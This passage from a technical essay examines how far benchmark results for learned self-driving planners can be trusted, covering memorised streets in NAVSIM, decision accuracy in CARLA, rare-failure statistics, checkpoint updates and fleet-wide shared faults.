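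Poh and colleagues trained one version of each planner on each split and compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. Comparing each planner's scores on the original and new test sets would be misleading, because the new test set contains different streets and may be easier or harder. For most of the 7,941 scenes, only the version trained on the original split had trained on another recording of the same street.

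| Planner | Trained on original split (PDMS) | Trained on new split (PDMS) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and LiDAR) | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 |
| LTF, a camera-only TransFuser | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 |
| Network from *Driving on Registers* | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 |
| Own motion only | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 |

The last network can't recognise a street, so its loss gives a rough estimate of how much of the other networks' losses is due to other differences between the two training sets. The rest is probably due to remembering streets. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where a recording in the original training set had passed within five metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The versions trained on the original split could also predict the shape of roads hidden from every camera almost as accurately as the shape of visible ones.

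Most of the drop in DiffusionDrive's average score came from more scenes in which it scored zero. Their share rose from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent, mainly because the planner left the road more often. Its average in the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points.

Training with more seeds on the original benchmark would not have revealed this problem, because the seeds could all have benefited from familiar streets and still agreed closely. Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive with three seeds on each split, and the score dropped by 5.4 to 6.6 points between splits in all nine pairings of seeds.

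Two experiments disagree about whether planners score higher in a city they were trained on. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data, and the score on Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIM's second version rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh, but tested DiffusionDrive and LTF on the ordinary recorded scenes of the first version. Both planners lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. The experiments used different planners, and NAVSIM's second version includes artificially redrawn views in which memory of the city may help less. For ordinary NAVSIM scores, the evidence from Poh and colleagues is stronger because it covers more planners and shows that the loss is mostly in Pittsburgh. There is also no obvious reason why removing a city from the training data should improve driving there, so the 3.7-point rise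 may be mostly noise.

Whether memorizing streets is a flaw depends on the claim in the safety case. A robotaxi company that operates in one mapped district can record every street in it, and the original split then resembles its situation quite well. But a developer who wants to expand to new districts needs the lower figure. Even in a familiar district, memorization becomes dangerous when a street changes. Poh and colleagues give an example of planners reproducing a place's old map labels although the cameras showed something else.

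### A good driving score and the wrong decision

The safety of an unprotected left turn depends on whether the car goes or waits. The driving score combines the result of that decision with route completion and every other infraction. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) built CARLA tests that vary one factor at a time to find where a planner's decision changes.

In one test, two parked cars narrow the road in twelve steps, from a gap of 3.64 metres to none. The test car is 1.84 metres wide, and Bulat and colleagues count any gap below 2.30 metres as blocked, to allow for mirrors and clearance. Two other tests are left turns across oncoming traffic, one varying the traffic's speed and the other its spacing. For these turns, the researchers measure the gaps that actually occur, and the right decision is to wait if even a car that is already rolling could not cross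 with half a second to spare.

They then calculate

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable runs that the car completes without contact + share of blocked runs in which it stops)

where "blocked" includes gaps in traffic that are too short. Suppose a planner passes cleanly in 18 of 24 passable runs and never stops in 12 blocked ones. Its accuracy is ½ × (0.75 + 0) = 0.375. A car that never moves scores 0.5, and so does one that always goes, provided it gets through every passable gap without contact. Bulat and colleagues average the result over the three tests.

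| Planner | Driving score | Decision accuracy | Stops at a blocked road (of 12) | Waits for traffic (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written expert | 79.8 | 0.74 | 12 | 13 |
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 | 12 | 6 |
| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 | 0 | 3 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 | 11 | 0 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| TF++ | 59.5 | 0.49 | 12 | 0 |

BridgeDrive, the planner that MOVER builds on, has the third-best driving score in the table but the worst decision accuracy. It never stopped at a blocked road, and it pushed a parked car as far as 55 metres. TF++ stopped every time but has the lowest driving score.

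The scoring rule helps to explain this. A car that stops in front of a blockage loses the points for the rest of the route, while a car that hits a vehicle and carries on keeps 60 per cent of its score. On the blocked roads, SimLingo made contact and kept driving in all 12 runs, averaging 52.2 points. The planners that always stopped averaged between 38 and 41. Contact doesn't always lead to a higher score, though, as BridgeDrive averaged only 36.1 on the same roads.

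However, a road completely closed by parked cars is unusual, and each planner made only three runs at each width. The threshold for calling a gap too short is also a convention, and even the expert, which knows exactly where every vehicle is, waited at fewer than half of the gaps classed as too short. When Bulat and colleagues repeated the calculation with margins between zero and one second, the expert and TFv6 still ranked highest, and BridgeDrive and SimLingo still ranked lowest.

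In another of their tests, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left enough room to pass. The expert program hit it in all 36 runs, and so did TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which had learned from that program's driving. Retraining them with new seeds would probably not help, because the program they learn from makes the same mistake.

### One change in conditions

A test can also resemble the training data in its weather and light. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, described driving conditions by five factors: surroundings, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They trained networks under one set of conditions and then changed one, two or three factors at a time. Each test ran in closed loop for just under seven seconds in VISTA, a simulator that generates new views from real recordings.

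One of their networks succeeded in every test in the conditions it had trained on, a rural road on a dry summer day. Its success rate averaged 63 per cent when one factor changed, 56 per cent when two changed and 49 per cent when three changed. Across their networks, moving from the country to the city reduced success by about 31 per cent on average, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by about 10 per cent, and rain reduced it by about 7 per cent.

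The effects did not simply add up. City and night together lowered performance by 29 per cent, slightly less than either did alone, while changing from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered it by 81 per cent. A developer therefore can't test each condition separately and calculate the result for a combination.

Moving from autumn to spring reduced success by 85 per cent, but moving from summer to spring reduced it by only 15 per cent, so the particular recordings probably matter as well as the season. Mallak and Maalouf tested networks that output steering and throttle directly, which are simpler than current planners. Networks that used image features from large pretrained models did much better, with success rates above 80 per cent even after three changes. The size of the drop therefore won't carry over to every planner. But the perfect score under familiar conditions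 did not predict the drop, and the same could happen with a planner tested only in the daylight and weather of its training data.

### What a record without failures can prove

Even if the test measures exactly the right thing, its scenes are independent and representative, and the planner passes all of them, we still need to know how high the planner's true failure rate could be.

If the planner fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, set this to 0.05:

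(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to time and distance. For example, after T hours without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/T per hour with 95 per cent confidence.

| Test passed without a failure | Size | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 220 routes | 1.4% of routes |
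| The same routes, by distance | 33 km | one per 11 km |
| NAVSIM | 12,146 scenes of 4 seconds, or 13.5 hours | one per 4.5 hours |

A planner that failed once every five hours would be useless as a driver, yet it could well pass every scene in NAVSIM. The true bound on the failure rate is even weaker, because scenes from the same drive resemble each other. If the 12,146 scenes came in groups of 20, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide only as much evidence as about 4,200 independent scenes. A perfect score would then rule out only failure rates higher than one every hour and a half.

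Actual planners do collide in the benchmark. The network from *Driving on Registers* averages 99.0 on the collision term in the tests by Löwens and colleagues. Since hitting a static object deducts only half of that term, this corresponds to between 121 and 243 collisions in 13.5 hours, or one every three to seven minutes. It would probably crash far less often on the road, because the benchmark's scenes are unusually hard, the other vehicles never react, and the planner has to follow its first plan for four seconds without correcting it. The benchmark can therefore overstate a planner's danger as well as understate it, so its failure rate isn't an estimate of the rate on the road.

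### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. They used a rate for American drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, it would have to drive

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. At the same speed, the 13.5 hours of NAVSIM would correspond to about 340 miles, so the benchmark would have to be some 800,000 times as large.

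The human rate varies too little from year to year to alter the conclusion. Between 2014 and 2024 the United States had roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which puts the required distance between about 215 and 275 million miles. One death during the test would raise the higher figure to about 435 million. Measuring the car's own death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the car matched the human rate.

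Comparing rates of less serious crashes takes much less driving. American police record roughly six million crashes a year over 3.2 trillion miles, or one for every 530,000 miles. About 1.6 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show that a car does no worse, and a moderately sized fleet can drive that far in a few months. But fewer minor crashes don't guarantee fewer deaths. A planner could avoid most low-speed collisions and still misjudge the occasional fast vehicle when turning left.

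### Are benchmarks only meant for comparing planners?

The builders of these benchmarks can reply that they meant to show which of two methods is better, not to certify a car, and that this comparison doesn't require measuring accidents per mile. The study by Poh and colleagues offers some support, since all four planners kept the same order when trained on the new split. However, the gaps between their scores changed. DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrank from 6.4 to 4.2 points, and the *Driving on Registers* network's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3.

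Benchmark scores can reliably rank two planners only if the difference between them is larger than the effects unrelated to driving skill. Familiar streets alone can shift a comparison by two or three points, so a ten-point lead on NAVSIM is probably large enough, but a half-point lead may not be. The benchmark also has to reward the behaviour that the developer cares about. If the developer cares about stopping for a blocked road, the driving score can put the planners in the wrong order even when it is measured precisely.

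### Do harder scenes make up for a short test?

Benchmark builders deliberately choose difficult scenes, so an hour of NAVSIM can reasonably be counted as many hours of ordinary driving. Suppose that scenes like those in NAVSIM make up a tenth of driving time and that the planner never fails in the rest. Then 13.5 hours without a failure are equivalent to 135 hours on the road, and the upper bound on the failure rate falls from one per 4.5 hours to one per 45 hours.

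The developer would need to know that share for the intended operational design domain and have separate evidence about the easy nine tenths, but the benchmark provides neither. A scene in which holding speed and direction works well can still be dangerous for a particular planner. For example, a network that brakes for shadows on an empty road would fail mostly in scenes that the benchmark leaves out. Even with a generous share, the result is far from the rates that matter for deaths.

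### Estimating rare failures in simulation

The most promising reply is that a developer can simulate the dangerous situations far more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. The method is called importance sampling. If p(x) is how often situation x occurs on the road and q(x) is how often the developer simulates it, then each simulated case gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed cases, divided by the total number of cases.

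Take the left turn again, with invented numbers. One turn in 10,000 involves an oncoming van at 80 km/h or more, and the planner misjudges one such van in 100. Its true failure rate is then one per million turns. In 10,000 ordinary simulated turns, the developer would expect a single fast van and almost certainly no failure. Instead, the developer makes half of the 10,000 vans fast. Each of these cases has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 of the 5,000 end in failure, and the estimate is

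50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000001

or one per million, with a standard error of about 14 per cent. Without the method, the developer would need 50 million turns to see 50 failures.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of how often fast vans occur. If the true frequency at these junctions is one in 5,000, the failure rate is twice as high as calculated. Rare situations have the frequencies that are hardest to estimate, so the developer may need a great deal of recorded traffic just to set the weights.

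It also helps only with dangers that the developer has thought of. Suppose the planner passed all of the other 5,000 turns in the example, which had ordinary vans. By the rule of three, its failure rate on ordinary turns could still be as high as 600 per million, which would make the estimate of one per million meaningless. To rule out a rate above one per million, the developer also has to simulate three million ordinary turns. That is feasible with a fast simulator and a planner that works from a list of objects, but it takes much more computation when the simulator has to generate camera images. More turns also won't test the planner on a motorcycle hidden behind the van if the simulator never produces one.

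Finally, the planner has to fail in the simulator about as often as it would on the road in the same situation. Importance sampling makes this harder to ensure because it concentrates on unusual cases, for which there is the least real driving to compare with. Bulat and colleagues had a simple version of this problem when preparing roadside objects for CARLA. Seven of their 23 candidates passed every preliminary check but tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road once the simulator's physics took effect. Those failures were easy to see, but a developer would need measurements from real traffic to notice that simulated drivers brake half a second too early.

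## Does behaviour stay the same across updates and vehicles?

A test result applies to one checkpoint running on the developer's own computers. In deployment, the company regularly replaces the checkpoint and runs each version in hundreds or thousands of cars whose computers and sensors differ slightly.

### Better on average, worse at some junctions

Suppose a developer tests the old checkpoint A and its replacement B on the same 1,000 simulated left turns, with these invented results:

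| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 880 | 20 |
| A fails | 60 | 40 |

A passes 900 turns and B passes 940, so the success rate rises from 90 to 94 per cent. But B fails 20 turns that A handled. These are the negative flips. The success rate depends only on the difference between gains and losses:

change in success rate = (gained − lost) / n = (60 − 20) / 1,000 = 4 points

The two averages alone are not enough to work out how many turns B had lost. B fails 60 turns in all, so the number could be anything from 0 to 60.

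A new failure can be more dangerous than an old one. If the company knows that A fails at a certain junction, it can route its cars around it. It can't yet do this for the 20 places where B fails and A did not, because nobody has identified them.

Some flips appear even when the developer changes only the seed, as with the two Pluto checkpoints, so the developer has to compare an update's flips with the number that retraining alone would cause. If an update has no overall effect, each changed case is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The developer can then use McNemar's test to calculate how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be by chance.

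### Seven updates to a deployed planner

In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated a developer repeatedly updating a planner after release. They used two planners that work from lists of detected objects, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. For each, they chose one checkpoint to represent the version in service. They then fine-tuned it (continued its training on new data) on seven groups of nuPlan recordings, one after another, including "waiting for a pedestrian" and "stationary in traffic".

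They compared four ways of updating:

- Full fine-tuning changes all the weights.
- Adapter training freezes the existing network and trains small added layers, about 1 per cent of the weights.
- Replay does the same but mixes in 512 stored examples from each group already learned.
- Gradient projection also trains adapters, but removes the part of each correction that would most affect what the network does on earlier groups.

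Each method ran three times per planner, for 24 runs in total. Two of the three runs used the same group order with different training seeds, and the third reversed the order. The main test used 56 closed-loop scenarios of 20 seconds each, eight from every group. The car passes a scenario if it causes no collision, stays on the road, drives in the right direction and makes at least a fifth of the expected progress. The closed-loop score, from 0 to 1, also reflects driving quality.

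| Planner and method | Score, seed 1 | Score, seed 2 | Score, reverse order | Scenarios lost / gained (seed 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PlanTF as deployed** | 0.528 | | | passes 32 of 56 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.289 | 0.364 | 19 / 4 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 0.321 | 0.454 | 12 / 4 |
| Replay | 0.454 | 0.428 | 0.482 | 9 / 5 |
| Gradient projection | 0.406 | 0.367 | 0.510 | 9 / 3 |
| **Diffusion Planner as deployed** | 0.823 | | | passes 48 of 56 |
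| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 0.488 | 0.679 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.776 | 28 / 2 |
| Replay | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.786 | 1 / 2 |
| Gradient projection | 0.832 | 0.745 | 0.821 | 1 / 3 |

After full fine-tuning, PlanTF failed 19 of the 32 scenarios it used to pass and passed 4 of the 24 it used to fail. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. Retraining noise can't explain the imbalance either. Two seeds of the same method disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios, but those disagreements should be gains about as often as losses.

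An open-loop test would have missed much of this. In all 12 PlanTF runs, the final planner had a lower closed-loop score and passed a smaller share of scenarios than the deployed checkpoint, whether or not the other traffic reacted. In 6 of those runs, however, its plans were closer to the human drivers' paths, so a developer who released every update that reduced the open-loop error would have released six worse planners.

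A different kind of fine-tuning led to the same conflict. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, adapted a planner to new regions and measured how far its plans strayed sideways from the line of the starting lane. Fine-tuning on three nuPlan cities reduced this distance in the city they had left out, but closed-loop driving got worse. Two other adaptation methods kept the distance small, but their plans barely moved the car or took no account of the scene.

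### Forgetting is the wrong comparison

Researchers who study repeated training usually look for forgetting by comparing the final network's result on each group with its result just after it learned that group. By this measure, the PlanTF updates look harmless. Averaged over the 12 runs, the closed-loop score on earlier groups fell by only 0.007, well within the uncertainty of the test.

The loss had happened before that comparison begins. Li and colleagues separate the two parts with a simple identity for seven groups:

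final change = change by the time each group is learned + 6/7 × later change

The factor is 6/7 because no update follows the last group. For PlanTF this gives −0.130 + 6/7 × (−0.007) = −0.136, which matches the measured −0.135 to within rounding. Almost all of the loss was already present when the planner had just trained on the scenes being scored. In the main runs, the first update caused between 44 and 93 per cent of the loss, although PlanTF's original training had included the group used in that update. The update method may therefore have caused more of the loss than unfamiliar data did.

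Many individual results also changed while the average stayed flat. On the groups they had already learned, the 12 PlanTF runs later lost 116 passes and gained 117, so a company that saw only the net gain of one would think that nothing had changed.

### No measurable improvement

None of the four methods measurably improved on the deployed planner in closed loop. Li and colleagues calculated 96 confidence intervals for the final change, covering the 24 runs, two measures and two kinds of traffic, and none lay entirely above zero.

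With only 56 scenarios, though, the test would miss small gains. It has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in score of about 0.17 for PlanTF and 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on 630 scenarios for one run of each method. All eight updated planners scored below the deployed ones, including the two Diffusion Planner versions that had looked slightly better on the 56 scenarios. Those two scored 0.820 and 0.829 on the larger set, against 0.851 for the deployed checkpoint.

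Learning the groups one at a time explains part of the loss. When the researchers mixed all seven groups and fine-tuned once, PlanTF reached 0.480 instead of 0.258, still below the 0.528 it started from.

### Two seeds, two verdicts

Updating Diffusion Planner with gradient projection gave different results for two seeds, even though the method, data and order were the same. The updated planner scored 0.832 with one seed and 0.745 with the other, compared with 0.823 for the deployed checkpoint. A developer who ran only one seed could therefore have reported either a small improvement or a clear loss.

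The confidence intervals don't prevent this. For the first seed, the interval for the change runs from −0.054 to +0.074, which shows no detectable change. For the second, it runs from −0.137 to −0.028, which shows worse performance. Both intervals describe the uncertainty from testing only 56 scenarios. They don't include training variance, so each can be correct for its own checkpoint and still be weak evidence about the method.

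### The order of the updates

The ranking of the four methods depended more on the order of the groups than on the seed. Li and colleagues ranked the methods by nine measures and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Comparison | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Two seeds, same order | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Original and reversed order | 0.41 | −0.03 |

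The "stationary in traffic" group explains much of the difference for Diffusion Planner. Wherever this group came in the order, adapter training on it raised the planner's open-loop error on the other groups by about 8 to 10 metres, or about 4 metres in a smaller test with 10,000 training samples per group. The final score was 0.318 in the original order, where this group came last, and 0.776 in the reversed order, where it came first and later updates repaired most of the damage. In a further test with the group in fourth place, the planner collapsed again and recovered after the next update. Replay and gradient projection prevented the collapse, except when the group came first and there was nothing earlier to protect.

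Someone who looks only at the final checkpoint could therefore conclude that replay is essential (it leads plain adapters by 0.51) or almost useless (it leads by 0.01). Every version released to cars on the road must be safe, including the one from the week of the collapse.

These results have several limits. The study covers only two planners and compares two seeds for only one order of updates. The updates are rearranged nuPlan recordings rather than fleet data in the order it arrived. The group names describe the data only loosely, because in five of the seven groups fewer than 5 per cent of the training samples are of the named type. The researchers trained PlanTF's "deployed" checkpoint themselves, and it fails 24 of 56 scenarios, so a company would be unlikely to release it. They say the collapses may be partly due to training without averaging the weights over recent steps, a common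 way to stabilise such planners.

The experiments probably differ most from practice in their data, because none of the methods kept examples from the planner's original training set. Developers can retrain on everything they have, as Woven Planet's engineers did at regular intervals, and they can reject a bad candidate. The experiments therefore show that a plausible update can make a planner worse and that the usual measures may not reveal it, but they don't show that updates usually make planners worse.

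### Do old test miles count for a new checkpoint?

Suppose checkpoint A has driven tens of millions of miles without a death, and the company now wants to replace it with checkpoint B. On a strict view, none of those miles count as evidence that B is safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testing on the same software version that the safety claim covers. It says that reusing data from earlier versions of a machine-learned component is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain what changed inside the component. A more generous view is that all the miles count because B is an improved version of A.

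Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have worked on conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the assessor has to state a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate before seeing any test results. When the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that choice. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the method uses whichever distribution fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer.

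Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to deaths per mile. Their target is the rate for American drivers that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The assessor starts with two beliefs:

- With 90 per cent confidence, A is at least a hundred times safer than the target.
- With confidence φ, B is no worse than A.

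For A alone, the first belief reduces the distance needed to meet the target with 95 per cent confidence from 275 million miles to 69 million. Now suppose A has driven those 69 million miles without a death, and φ is 0.99. The least favourable distribution contains three possibilities:

| Possibility | Weight before | Chance of A's clean record | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both a hundred times safer than the target | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.883 |
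| A and B both just miss the target | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| A practically never fails, but B just misses the target | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

The chance of a clean record over n miles at a rate of r deaths per mile is (1 − r)ⁿ, so in the second row it is (1 − 0.0000000109)^69,000,000 ≈ 0.47. The confidence that B meets the target is the first product as a share of all three:

0.883 / (0.883 + 0.047 + 0.010) ≈ 0.94

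That is just short of 95 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, B has to drive about 19 million miles of its own without a death. If φ were 1, A's miles would count in full and B would not have to drive any. If φ is only 0.8, B needs about 170 million miles.

Zhao and colleagues explain that the last figure is so much higher than the 69 million A needed because the assessment of A began with a strong direct belief in its safety. For B, the assessor has only a fairly doubtful comparison with A.

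The method depends on its assumption in the third row of the table, which represents an update that made a good planner worse. A's clean record isn't evidence against this possibility, because A would have a clean record in that case too. With φ at 0.8, the three weights are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Even if A's record were long enough to rule out the second row entirely, confidence in B could not exceed 0.7 / 0.9, or 78 per cent, until B itself had driven. A very long record for A can even increase the distance B has to drive, since it makes the third row more likely.

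The conclusion therefore depends on the evidence for φ, and *ContinualDrive* gives reason not to assume a high value. Only 3 of its 24 updated planners scored above the deployed checkpoint on the main closed-loop test, each by less than 0.01. A real company would have rejected most of the others, and a simulator score isn't a death rate. But the evidence for φ has to come from that testing and rejection, and training on more data is not enough. The belief also concerns only the overall rate, so B could be no worse than A in total and still have become worse at left turns.

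An assessor has more information when only the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer in the same city. Adverse situations make up 14 per cent of driving in winter and 9 per cent in summer, which supports a φ of 0.9. At that value, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work. A new checkpoint has no equally simple quantity to count, since two sets of weights can look almost the same and produce different driving.

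The old records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor who tries to be cautious can still be overconfident in it. The paper also points to "confidence bootstrapping", which Bishop and colleagues have worked out for self-driving cars. The company begins with little driving, claims safety only for a short period ahead, and extends the claim as the record grows. An update would restart at least part of that process.

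### One checkpoint in many cars

Even without an update, the same weights don't guarantee the same driving. The differences between cars are small, and for most plans they make no difference. They matter in the close decisions, such as the left turn ahead of the van. (The numbers in the following examples are invented.)

**Reduced precision.** Developers often store a network's weights with fewer digits in the car than in training, because this takes less memory and power. Suppose the network scores "go" at 4.13 and "wait" at 4.11. If the car's computer rounds to one decimal place, both become 4.1, and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. In a real network, rounding happens in every layer, so it can also put "wait" ahead of "go". The rounded network is in effect a new checkpoint, and test results for the original apply to it only to the extent that the two make the same choices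 in individual cases.

The chips in two generations of a car's computer may round the same calculation differently. This affects a finished checkpoint much less than a training run, because no further training magnifies the difference. The difference can grow only through feedback from the car's own driving, as each action changes the planner's next input.

Processing delays can change how a planner behaves. A checkpoint that turns only when an approaching van is more than 3.5 seconds away will turn if its camera image shows the van 3.6 seconds away. But if the computer was busy and the image is 0.15 seconds old, a van travelling at 50 km/h is about 2 metres closer than it appears. It is really 3.45 seconds away, so the checkpoint turns when the gap is too short. A simulator that pauses until the planner has finished will never show this error.

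**Sensor calibration.** A camera that points half a degree to one side misplaces a van 50 metres away by about 44 centimetres. Feedback can enlarge a constant error like this. In the earlier model of lane keeping, the steadier car settled 50 centimetres from the path. If a misaligned sensor doubles the error added at each step, the same checkpoint settles one metre away. That car would then drive close to the lane boundary while the others in the fleet stayed well inside it.

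A developer can measure these effects by running the same recordings through the test computer and the car's computer and counting the plans that differ. Recordings can't show what happens after a different plan moves the car, so the close cases also need a closed-loop test on the actual hardware.

### Planners that use random numbers

The same checkpoint of a diffusion planner can return different plans for the same scene, because the planner starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path.

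In *CoWorld-VLA*, Xiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the noise seed affects the score of a planner that works from a single front-camera image. They kept the trained weights fixed and ran the NAVSIM test with six different seeds. The PDM score averaged 89.98, with a standard deviation of 0.013.

This is test noise rather than training variance, because the seeds changed only the noise from which a single checkpoint drew its plans. Xiang and colleagues also note this and say that training several models would have required too many resources.

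The figure is also an average over about 12,000 scenes, in which most of the variation cancels out. If the scenes vary independently, the score of a typical scene has a standard deviation of about

0.013 × √12,146 ≈ 1.4 points

A spread like that could come from tiny changes in every scene, or from about ten scenes in which the planner is equally likely to score 100 or 0 while the rest never change. The second case would matter for safety, but the average doesn't show which case applies. In either case, the random numbers have little effect on this planner's NAVSIM score. They could have a larger effect in closed loop, where each plan affects the next.

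A developer can remove this variation by fixing the random numbers. Li and colleagues did this for Diffusion Planner and repeated 2,048 closed-loop cases with the deployed checkpoints, and no result changed. Fixing the random numbers makes a test repeatable, but it helps less on the road because no two cars receive exactly the same input.

### The cost of consistency

A company has good reasons to want all its cars to drive alike, but identical software repeats the same fault in every car. Suppose one human driver in a thousand habitually turns left in front of fast vans, and so does one checkpoint in a thousand. Among 1,000 human drivers, about one will have the habit. A fleet of 1,000 cars that share a checkpoint also contains one such car on average, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that every car has the habit, and otherwise none do.

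If each car makes 20 unprotected left turns a day and one turn in 500 involves a fast van, the single human driver meets the dangerous situation about once every 25 days, while the faulty fleet of 1,000 cars meets it 40 times a day. A fleet therefore needs stricter testing before release than one driver does, even if the two are equally likely to have the fault.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has had faults of this kind. In May 2025 it filed a recall of 1,212 cars with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, because their software could drive them into gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 cars that could drive past stopped school buses. Perception may have contributed to these failures as much as planning, but in both cases the recalled cars shared a software fault and the remedy was new software.

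When every car shares a fault, one incident can reveal it and one update can correct it across the fleet, whereas a thousand human drivers would each have to unlearn a habit separately. But the update may not work. In the school-bus case, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. Even an update that fixes the fault is a new checkpoint, so any negative flips (situations the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong) also reach every car.

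## What reduces the variance or limits the harm it can do?

A developer can change the training recipe so that it produces more similar checkpoints, or accept the variance and design the car so that a bad checkpoint does less damage.

### Making training runs more alike

Pretraining gives part of the network the same starting weights in every run. For CILRS, starting from ImageNet weights reduced the variance between runs a lot in empty streets but hardly at all in dense traffic. Simplified input images, like those of the Hybrid planner, remove details such as lighting that a network might otherwise rely on. This should also reduce variance, but five seeds were too few to establish that Hybrid's spread was really smaller.

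More varied data should reduce underspecification. For example, recordings of fast oncoming vans help rule out networks that judge a gap by distance alone. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a planner at Woven Planet on 5, 50, 150 and 300 hours of driving. Its average distance from the human path at four seconds fell from 2.52 metres to 1.53, 1.22 and 1.18. Planners trained on less than 50 hours had far more collisions, and some never started moving. But the paper reports only one distance for each amount of data, so we can't tell whether planners trained from different seeds also became more alike. We also can't tell whether the turning data that Niendorf and Agon credit with fixing their early planner's turns had this effect. More data alone is probably not enough, because the larger image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained on far more data still disagreed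 when the contrast changed.

Weight averaging acts on the noise of the training steps. After each step, the program updates a running average, for example

new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current weights

and the developer deploys the average instead of the final weights. Noise from individual steps then largely cancels out. Block and colleagues found this effective against the swings in their walking robots. It works within one run, though, and two runs can still settle on different driving habits. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a useless one, because the same unit may do different jobs in each.

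Training on closed-loop outcomes targets the feedback that magnifies small errors. Vitelli and colleagues approximated this more simply by shifting the recorded car off its path during training, so that the network learned to steer back. In the toy model of lane keeping, this lowers the factor *a* below 1. However, their planner occasionally failed to give way to oncoming traffic near traffic lights, which they attributed to the artificial shifts.

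Training in a simulator exposes the planner to the consequences of its own plans. This can teach the planner in every run to recover from mistakes, but it can also make the runs differ more, since each collects different experience. To find out which effect is stronger, a developer would have to train the same planner with and without the simulator, using several seeds for each.

### Running several checkpoints at once

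An ensemble reduces the car's dependence on any one checkpoint. The developer trains several checkpoints from the same recipe, the car runs them all on the same scene, and a program combines their plans into one.

The obvious way to combine plans is to average their positions at each moment. Suppose each plan's sideways error has variance σ², and the errors of any two plans have correlation ρ. The average of k plans then has an error variance of

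σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ = 0.4, five checkpoints reduce the variance to 0.52σ². Even a thousand can't bring it below 0.4σ² or remove the errors that all the checkpoints share.

Averaging plans from different checkpoints is dangerous when the plans represent different decisions. If a parked car blocks the middle of the road, one checkpoint may pass 1.5 metres to its left and another 1.5 metres to its right. Both plans are safe, but their average goes through the car.

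A safer program picks one complete plan, for example the one with the smallest total distance from all the others. If three plans pass on the left and two on the right, it will normally pick one that passes on the left. It also has to stick to that choice for a while, or the car will swerve whenever the majority changes. Alternating between checkpoints, which helped with Pluto, also avoids mixing their plans.

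Disagreement between checkpoints can also serve as a warning. The program measures how far apart their plans are after, say, three seconds, and slows the car or alerts a human if the distance exceeds a threshold. This should work well for the fast van, where one checkpoint turns and another waits, but it works badly when checkpoints share a failure. The second Pluto checkpoint shared more than half of the first one's collision failures, and if both made the same mistake in those cases, comparing their plans would have given no warning.

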